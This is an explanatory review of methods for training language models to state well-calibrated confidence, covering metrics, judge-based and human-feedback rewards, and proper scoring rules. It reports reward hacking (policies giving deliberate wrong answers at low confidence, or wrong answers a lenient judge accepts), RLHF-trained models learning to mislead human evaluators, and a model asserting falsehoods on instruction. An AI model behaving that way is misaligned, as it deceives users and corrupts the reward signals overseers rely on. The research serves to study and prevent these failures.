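# Judge Feedback and Human Correction as Ways to Train Better-Calibrated Language Models

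## What calibration is and how a judge enters training

A large language model is calibrated when the confidence it gives its answers matches how often they are right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain.

Calibration describes many answers taken together, because whether a single answer is right or wrong can't show that 70% confidence in it was wrong. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. A model that answers one question in ten correctly, and gives 10% confidence every time, is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Calibration matters because people ask these models medical, legal and scientific questions, and a reader who cannot check an answer has to rely largely on how sure it sounds.

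Researchers have proposed two ways to train models to be better calibrated. The first uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the outputs that scored well. The scores come from a judge, which is any model that scores another model's outputs. The second adds people, who correct the training labels, the judge or the outputs. In both, researchers call the model being trained the policy.

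### Where confidence can be read

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to the letter B can serve as its confidence in answer B. The model can also express confidence in writing, with a number such as "80% sure" or a hedging word such as "probably".

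These readings need not agree. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that a stated confidence of 80% is a string of tokens. A model could assign a probability of 0.99 to writing "80%", and nothing in the way it generates text ties the 80 to its chance of being right. Hedging words add another difficulty because someone has to translate them into numbers. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), crowdworkers in seven languages read hedged answers and gave lower and upper bounds for how sure the AI seemed. In English, the bounds were 0.23 apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Japanese readers took the strongest expressions to mean less certainty than other readers did.

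Terranova and colleagues then compared the readings across 23 versions of open models. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated numbers the worst. Some stated confidences fell below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time. When a smaller set of models answered freely, without options, hedging words did somewhat better than token probabilities, though both did badly. Token probabilities did worse here because in free text they partly reflect how fluent a phrase is.

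*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that providers often hide token probabilities. A common substitute is to ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back, but this multiplies the computation needed.

### Measuring it: twenty answers

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and ten at 0.6, and six are right in each group.

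Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of similarly confident answers, averaged across the groups and weighted by group size. A lower ECE means better calibration. For example, if half the answers have 0.9 confidence and a gap of 0.3, and the other half have 0.6 confidence and no gap, ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is again better. In the 0.9 group, the six right answers contribute 0.01 each and the four wrong ones contribute 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33. The 0.6 group averages 0.24, and the score over all twenty answers is 0.285.

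AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 here, no better than chance, because both groups have the same share of right answers.

If the model instead assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer, ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.24, because twelve of the twenty answers are right. AUROC is still 0.5, so the confidence doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. A more useful model would assign 0.9 to a group of ten answers with nine right, and 0.3 to a group of ten with three right.

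| Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.9, ten at 0.6 | 6 and 6 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| All twenty at 0.6 | 12 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 0.9, ten at 0.3 | 9 and 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Accuracy is 60% in every row. ECE does not distinguish the second row from the third, so Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report it in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* but do not use it to choose between methods. The Brier score penalizes both miscalibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

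Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, looked at how well models' confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in earlier work on factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean also withholding 52% of its correct answers. Good calibration alone therefore does not let a user filter out mistakes without losing many correct answers.

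### Factual and faithful calibration

The measures above assess factual calibration, which compares a model's confidence with the facts. Faithful calibration compares the confidence a model expresses with its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is true. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, stress that a model can look well calibrated against the facts and still misreport its internal state.

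*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) sets out the usual score, which is 1 minus the average absolute difference between how decisive each sentence of a response is and how confident the model is internally. If a sentence's decisiveness is 0.9 and the model's internal confidence is 0.6, the sentence scores 0.7.

Faithful calibration and factual calibration can conflict. If a model is internally certain of a false date, it must sound certain to be faithfully calibrated but express doubt to be factually calibrated. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think faithfulness is the more reachable goal, since it depends on whether the model's words match its internal state, not on facts about the outside world.

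A model's internal confidence has to be estimated, and different methods give different estimates. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to the same written-out reasoning. One uses the network's hidden states, one uses token probabilities, and one resamples each step and checks whether it comes out the same. For the model QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, average internal confidence was 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, respectively. The confidence expressed in the model's wording averaged 0.55, and the model answered 11% of the questions correctly. Part of the disagreement between methods comes from scaling, because the token-based method rescales an unbounded score to fit between 0 and 1. A claim that training made a model's wording more faithful to its internal confidence still depends on which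 estimate the researchers chose.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Many current training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains it as a comparison among several answers to one question.

If the policy writes four answers that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, the group average is 0.6. Subtracting the average from each score gives that answer's advantage: +0.3, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. It limits how much the policy can change in one step, and many versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The original version also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores,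 but Liu and colleagues and Agnihotri and Kapoor omit this step. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the policy's weights.

In the standard form, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the top-scoring answer reads "certainly 1912", the training step makes the model more likely to produce "certainly" as well as the date. Training can therefore raise or lower confidence without anyone intending it.

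### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's preferences. Lambert describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a base model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, which takes an answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, the reward model replaces the human raters and scores the answers of the model being trained. The reward model is a judge in the sense used here, but its score predicts what people would prefer, not the probability that an answer is true.

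Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human preferences with a model's. The method took its name from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, in which a language model read two answers along with a written principle and picked the better one. RLHF then used its choices as if people had made them. A prompted language model can also score answers directly during training, often against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular question. Agnihotri and Kapoor list recent cases including DeepSeek-V4, whose policy acts as its own rubric-guided judge, and Kimi K3, which uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. They say none of the reports they reviewed on such models states whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

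The third source is an answer key. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the policy's answer with a reference, or runs its code against tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. This removes the judge's opinion, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess earns the same 1 as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer earns the same 0 as an error. The reward therefore encourages guessing and gives the policy no incentive to disclose that it is guessing. The paper proposes adding a term that scores the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one.

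Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI feedback is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. For calibration, bias is probably the greater worry, because random errors tend to average out over thousands of answers, but a judge that consistently favors confident prose pushes the policy in the same direction at every step.

### The two proposals, and where people can correct

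School mathematics and code with tests have answer keys, but many other questions people ask do not. The first proposal is to use a judge's verdict instead. The policy gives an answer and a confidence, the judge rules the answer right or wrong, and the reward depends on how well the confidence fits the ruling. The policy's calibration then depends on the judge's accuracy. If the policy is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, the judge accepts 70% of answers. A policy that learned this reward perfectly would state a confidence of 0.7 and be overconfident by ten percentage points. It might also learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is a form of reward hacking.

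Under the second proposal, people can step in at the label, the judge or the output.

Correcting a label means changing whether an answer is marked as right, or as better than another. People cannot check everything, so developers may send them only the difficult cases. Lambert describes pipelines in which people label a set of challenging items and AI provides feedback on most of the rest.

People can also correct the judge. In *VeriFine* (2026), which concerns models that reason about physical scenes, experts review disputed cases alongside the judge's scores and explanations. They can confirm the evaluation, change the score on one criterion, or clarify a vague criterion. They can also revise their own earlier scores, because the method treats human judgments as fallible.

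Correcting an output means editing the policy's text, such as by changing "certainly" to "probably", and training on the edited version. This is the most direct intervention, but it has a weakness that Yona and colleagues identify in all fixed examples of hedging. The right amount of doubt depends on the model's knowledge at the time, and training changes the model. Training a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has learned teaches it false doubt. The editor also cannot see the model's internal confidence, so cannot tell from the text alone whether a hedge was faithful to it.

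### Calibrating the judge is a different task

Much of the literature on "calibrating a judge" is about the judge's scores and does not measure the policy's confidence. Even for judges, the phrase has two meanings.

Calibrating a judge often means raising its agreement with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the usual loop: run the judge on items that experts have scored, measure how often and how closely the scores match, study the mismatches, change the judge's prompt and repeat. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.37 to 0.55 over about 50 such revisions. Kappa for the same prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs, so small gains are weak evidence that a revision helped. Higher agreement also does not turn a judge's scores into probabilities.

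In the stricter sense, which is the one used for policies, a judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Agnihotri and Kapoor aim for this by fitting two numbers on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. One stretches or compresses the judge's raw scores, the other shifts them up or down, and both stay fixed during training. With their fitted values, a raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.71. The adjusted scores reflect whatever the labels record, which may be correctness according to an answer key or human approval.

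Neither operation by itself teaches a policy to report its confidence honestly. Agnihotri and Kapoor reward the policy for correct mathematics and measure its accuracy, but they don't test whether it can say how likely it is to be right. A miscalibrated judge doesn't always do harm in such a setting. If all four scores in the GRPO example were 0.1 higher, the advantages would be unchanged, because the group average would rise by the same amount. The error matters when the reward compares the policy's stated confidence with the judge's score, since the policy can then learn to overstate its confidence by the same 0.1. To find out whether that has happened, experimenters need to collect a stated confidence with each answer and check it against labels that the judge did not supply.

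## What human ratings and preference training do to confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's calibration before and after post-training, the stage that turns a network trained to predict text into an assistant. OpenAI read GPT-4's confidence from its token probabilities instead of asking the model how confident it was. Using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, OpenAI grouped the answer choices by the probability GPT-4 gave them and calculated the share of each group that was correct. Before post-training, the probabilities generally matched those shares. OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

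The model's calibration fell even though its accuracy held steady or rose. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI used, such as the bar exam, the versions before and after post-training did equally well on average. Post-training greatly improved the model's performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers.

The plots do not show which part of post-training was responsible. Human preferences supplied part of the reward, but OpenAI also had GPT-4 classify replies against written rules and rewarded the model being trained for following them. Not every change pushed towards certainty, as OpenAI noted that RLHF could also leave a model refusing harmless requests or "excessively hedging".

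### What developers reported in 2026

Developers now publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, includes results on abstention and wrong answers, but its honesty section lists no calibration test.

The abstention results come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions in 41 topics that the model answers without web access. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining to answer scores 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which is better than declining whenever *p* is above one half. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right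 answers and more wrong ones. The net score barely changed, so there was roughly one extra wrong answer for each extra right one.

A model's net score is weak evidence of its calibration. A model that answers 57% of questions correctly and declines the rest scores 0.57, and so does a model that never declines and answers 78.5% correctly. Neither the score nor the breakdown of grades records how sure the model sounded when it was wrong.

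Anthropic also ran MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own earlier answer when a user or the developer's instructions press it to. This is closer to faithful calibration, but MASK records only whether the model contradicted itself, not how much confidence it expressed. Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims that its own written reasoning had identified as false, such as that the moon landing was faked. Better estimates of its own accuracy would not prevent these confident falsehoods, because they come from obeying an instruction.

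OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, opens with the seven points that OpenAI considers most important about the model's safety. They cover topics such as hacking ability, monitoring and resistance to manipulation, but none mentions calibration, abstention or hallucination. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats when it answers harmless requests. That result concerns overcaution about sensitive topics, which a model could reduce without getting better at flagging doubtful facts.

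Anthropic says it still pays crowd workers to choose between outputs, but its results do not isolate the effect of those choices on confidence. Researchers looking for a cause have turned to older, smaller models whose reward models and preference data are public.

### The bias against hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the origin of confident wording in the training pipeline by examining the models, a reward model and the human choices used to train it. They distinguished strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", from weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's"; plain statements contain neither.

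They first compared versions of the same models. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version fine-tuned on instructions produced more weakeners than strengtheners, but the version trained with RLHF produced more strengtheners. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal between their base and chat versions.

They then tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They paired a question about a country's capital with replies that contained only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Correctness cannot explain the gap, because none of the replies contained an answer. But reward models normally score whole answers, so the gap might be a different size in real training.

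The human choices showed a weaker pattern. Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets used to train the reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Raters were therefore biased against hedges but not in favor of emphatic certainty.

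Part of this may be a reasonable preference for correct answers. When Zhou and colleagues put MMLU questions to nine chat models, 32% of the answers with weakeners were right, compared with 53% of those with strengtheners. A rater who ignored the hedging and picked the better answer would therefore still reject hedged answers more often. The preference datasets contain other questions and other models' answers, so the size of this effect is unknown. A reward model trained on such choices could still learn to penalize hedging itself, even when a wrong answer was properly hedged.

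The lack of a preference for strengtheners is only partly reassuring. People read plain statements as confident, so removing hedges is enough to make a model sound sure. In an experiment with 25 participants, Zhou and colleagues showed trivia questions with the opening words of an AI's reply and asked whether people would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners. When they saw a weakener, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

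In a follow-up game, an AI's overconfidence reduced users' accuracy for longer than excessive hedging did. Participants played 50 rounds, with feedback after each. In one version, the AI gave five wrong answers in confident wording during the first 20 rounds. Participants' accuracy averaged 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and 86% in the later rounds, when the AI's wording was reliable again. When the AI instead hedged five correct answers, accuracy started lower, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. With an AI that was calibrated throughout, accuracy averaged 97%.

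### Reward models and numerical confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test of reward models by changing only the stated confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy of an answer above the low-confidence copy, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its pair. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

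Training on such a reward should teach a model to state high confidence whatever it answers. Leng and colleagues compared versions of public models from before and after preference training, asking each to rate its confidence on commonsense questions from 0 to 10. The ratings covered more of the scale before training and clustered at the top afterward.

They then proposed two changes to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in many RLHF systems. The first, PPO-M, corrects the reward model. Its training data contain each preferred answer *c* and each rejected answer *r* twice, once with a high confidence *h* and once with a low confidence *l*. If R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the quantity to minimize is

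−log σ(R(*c*, *h*) − R(*c*, *l*)) − log σ(R(*r*, *l*) − R(*r*, *h*)).

The first term falls as the preferred answer scores better with high confidence than with low, and the second falls as the rejected answer scores better with low confidence than with high. The method needs no answer key, but it assumes that preferred answers deserve confidence. A preferred answer may only be the less wrong of the two, which is one reason Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality.

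The second change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its scores during training. The program removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer, and compares that score *q* with a running average *m* of recent scores. If *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

*q* + 2(*q* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if the policy states 0.9 confidence, and 1.1 if it states 0.1. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 with 0.9 confidence and 0.9 with 0.1 confidence. The policy therefore gets more reward when it states high confidence in answers that the reward model scores above average and low confidence in the others. But a score above average doesn't mean that an answer is correct, and the confidence that maximizes the reward for any one answer is always 0 or 1.

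Leng and colleagues trained two open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and checked their stated confidence against answer keys on six datasets. The table shows Llama3-8B's results on commonsense questions and TruthfulQA when it answered without written reasoning. In the third row, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, but training used the uncorrected reward model.

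| Training | Commonsense: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.21 | 0.59 | 72% | 0.46 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76% | 0.43 | 0.54 | 47% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 44% |
| PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 47% |
| PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77% | 0.35 | 0.49 | 45% |

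Ordinary PPO had mixed effects on calibration, although Leng and colleagues summarize it as making calibration worse. With direct answers, Llama3-8B's ECE fell on four of the six datasets, while Mistral-7B's rose on five, but by less than 0.02 each time. This is probably because the prompts in ordinary PPO never asked for a confidence, so the reward model had no stated numbers to reward. When the prompts did ask for one, Llama3-8B's ECE was higher than under ordinary PPO on five of the six datasets. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 throughout, so its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison between PPO with and without these prompts is the study's best evidence that the reward model's bias is passed on to the policy.

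Both corrections lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO on all six datasets and for both models, while accuracy always stayed within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary PPO. The gains in ECE were uneven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Llama3-8B got right only about 11% of the time without writing out its working, PPO-C reduced ECE from 0.88 to 0.80. AUROC improved less consistently. With PPO-M, Llama3-8B's AUROC rose on three datasets and fell on three. Much of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall rather than from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

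### Wrong answers that raters accept

Preference training can also make wrong answers more convincing even when the answers include no statement of confidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged the same models' answers before and after reinforcement learning.

In the reading comprehension task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced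 an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

For reading comprehension, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model built from verdicts that people had given, without a time limit, on similar arguments. They trained another with a general reward model built from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For programming, they based the reward on tests rather than human ratings. It was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, to imitate evaluators in a pilot study who had written only a few simple tests.

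| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, so the rise in approval did not reflect better answers. Wen and colleagues calculated the last column only from questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in the difficulty of the errors cannot explain the increase. The evaluators had not stopped trying either, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training.

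The evaluators' comments suggest that after training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented quotations and statistics more plausible. Before training, these arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Incorrect programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators also became surer of their mistakes, marking more of the wrong arguments as certainly correct.

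Wen and colleagues did not ask the models for a confidence, so the study measures persuasion and not calibration. The result still matters for calibration because a policy that learns to predict raters' verdicts will be overconfident if the raters are too lenient. If the policy is right half the time and raters accept all its right answers, approval rises from about 71% to about 83% when the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 41% to 65%. The policy's overconfidence rises with approval. Labels collected at the start of training would not reveal the shift.

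The study used small models, few programmers and tight time limits, and people with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, which points to the reward as the cause.

### Unstable ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not express a preference the rater really holds, although the studies of hedging and persuasion assume they do. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no settled opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording of the question.

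Researchers looked for pairs of scores that the same rater had given to very similar material, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot replies, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 35.7% of 673 pairs were. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another that made the same request in different technical language.

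The PluriHarms percentage probably overstates the problem. It comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the requests differed enough in meaning that a gap in scores could be justified. On the three pairs with equivalent meaning, 16.7% of the scores were more than 30 points apart.

More raters would not necessarily solve the problem, because the inconsistency was systematic. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. Excluding the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether this filtering produces a better reward model, and did not study confidence or hedging. Their results make it plausible that a hedge could sway a rater who has no firm view of the answer.

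This evidence shows a bias in particular datasets, reward models and rating tasks, but it does not show that every form of human feedback has the same bias. PPO-M, for example, also used preference data, but produced a reward model that favored low confidence on rejected answers. Overconfidence can also arise without human ratings, when a model is trained on an answer key. None of the studies directly compared ordinary raters with raters told to reward justified doubt. Zhou and colleagues recommend training raters to recognize their bias against uncertainty and adding more varied expressions of doubt to preference data, but they did not test either remedy.

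## Which reward formulas favour honest confidence

Grading with an answer key removes the biases of human raters, but it does not reward a model for reporting its confidence honestly. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model's answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is *p* whether the model states 5% confidence or 95%, so the reward does not train the stated confidence.

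The same reward favors guessing, since even a 1% chance of being right beats the 0 for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed grade this way.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

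### Subtracting the squared error

Damani and colleagues keep the point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence (the Brier score for a single answer). If the policy states confidence *c*, the reward is 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. At 0.9 confidence, these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81. At 0.1 confidence, they are 0.19 and −0.01.

The expected reward is

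*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The last term penalises misreporting and is zero only when *c* equals *p*. An honest policy therefore earns *p*² on average, which rises with *p*, so a better answer still earns more. If *p* is 0.6, reporting 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while reporting 0.9 earns 0.27 and reporting 1 earns 0.20.

Any particular answer is already right or wrong, so *p* reflects the limits of the policy's knowledge. Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which it is.

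The point for correctness is essential. With the squared error alone, a policy that honestly states its probability *p* of being right earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is below zero unless the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The policy can always get zero, the highest possible reward, by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. Accuracy fell to zero when Damani and colleagues trained a model this way.

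The combined reward also changes how much a model gains from improving. Raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the honest reward, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. Under the 0/1 reward, both improvements add 0.1. The combined reward never discourages progress on hard questions, but it increases only slightly when a model makes that progress.

### Why log loss can fail

Log loss, another common proper scoring rule, is −ln *c* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as *c* approaches 1. Subtracting log loss from the correctness point gives a reward of 1 + ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one.

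The best stated confidence is still *p*, but honest answers can now earn less than deliberate errors. At *p* = 0.5, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns ln 1, or 0. Under the squared-error version, the honest answer's expected reward is 0.25, which is higher than the 0 earned by the deliberate error.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They calculate that under the log-loss version, an honest attempt earns more than a deliberate error only when *p* is above about 0.648. When *p* is below about 0.27, the reward for an honest attempt falls as the answer becomes more likely to be correct.

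If the expected reward for honest confidence falls anywhere as accuracy rises, a policy can earn more by becoming less accurate. Suppose an honest policy would earn more with a 10% chance of being right than with its actual 20%. It can give its best answer half the time and nonsense the other half, and state 10% confidence throughout. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated, but it gives half as many right answers.

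Increasing the reward for correctness does not always stop a model from scoring better with a wrong answer at low confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward must be at least as large as the scoring rule's penalty for a right answer minus its penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence, *c*. For squared error, this difference is 1 − 2*c*, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of one point is enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − *c*)/*c*), which grows without limit as *c* approaches zero, so no fixed reward is enough.

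Limiting the range of confidences solves the problem. Tan and colleagues had models state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, then converted it so that the lowest possible value was 1/202. Within that range, log loss is safe if its weight is about 0.19 instead of 1. A policy may also not learn to exploit a loophole that exists in theory, as happened when Damani and colleagues trained with log loss on real questions instead of a toy task.

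### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues set out what a reward must do to rule out this kind of hacking. Their theory covers a policy that gives one answer and one confidence, with every answer either entirely right or entirely wrong. Let *R*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer at confidence *c*, and *W*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. They require three properties:

1. Interpretability: *R*(*c*) rises with *c*, and *W*(*c*) falls.
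2. Proper scoring: for every *p*, the expected reward *pR*(*c*) + (1 − *p*)*W*(*c*) is highest at *c* = *p* and nowhere else.
3. Best effort: the reward for honesty, *pR*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*W*(*p*), rises with *p*.

A weak version of the conditions allows ties. The 0/1 reward meets the weak version, because an honest report receives the same reward as any other, but it does not meet the strict one. The first condition is redundant, since Tan and colleagues prove that every proper score has that property. The property is still useful when the policy can state only whole percentages, because it ensures that the best choice is one of the two values on either side of *p*.

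Their main theorem turns the conditions into a test that anyone can apply to a formula. Assuming that *R* and *W* are smooth, with slopes *R*′ and *W*′, the reward passes the weak version exactly when

- there is a function *h* such that *h*(*c*) = *R*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) = *W*′(*c*)/*c* for every *c* between 0 and 1;
- *h*(*c*) is never positive;
- as confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

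If *h* is negative everywhere, the reward also passes the strict version.

The proof first fixes the policy's chance of being right at *p*. The expected reward then changes with the stated confidence *c* at the rate (*c* − *p*)*h*(*c*). When *h* is negative, the reward rises until *c* reaches *p* and then falls, so it is highest when the policy states its confidence honestly. If the policy is honest and *p* increases, the expected reward changes at the rate *R*(*p*) − *W*(*p*). Better answers therefore raise the expected reward as long as a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at the same confidence. Because *R* rises and *W* falls as confidence increases, this gap is smallest near zero confidence, and checking it there is enough.

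The reward used by Damani and colleagues passes the strict test because *h* is −2 throughout and right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. For correctness minus log loss, *h* is also negative, but as confidence approaches zero, the reward for a right answer falls towards minus infinity while the reward for a wrong one approaches 0, so this formula fails only the last check.

The table shows the average reward an honest policy earns under six formulas. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 under all of them, so a negative entry means that answering wrong on purpose earns a higher reward than an honest attempt. The last row is a formula that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid.

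| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Squared error only | −(1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 1 − (1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² | −2*c*² | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 1 + ln *c* | ln(1 − *c*) | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
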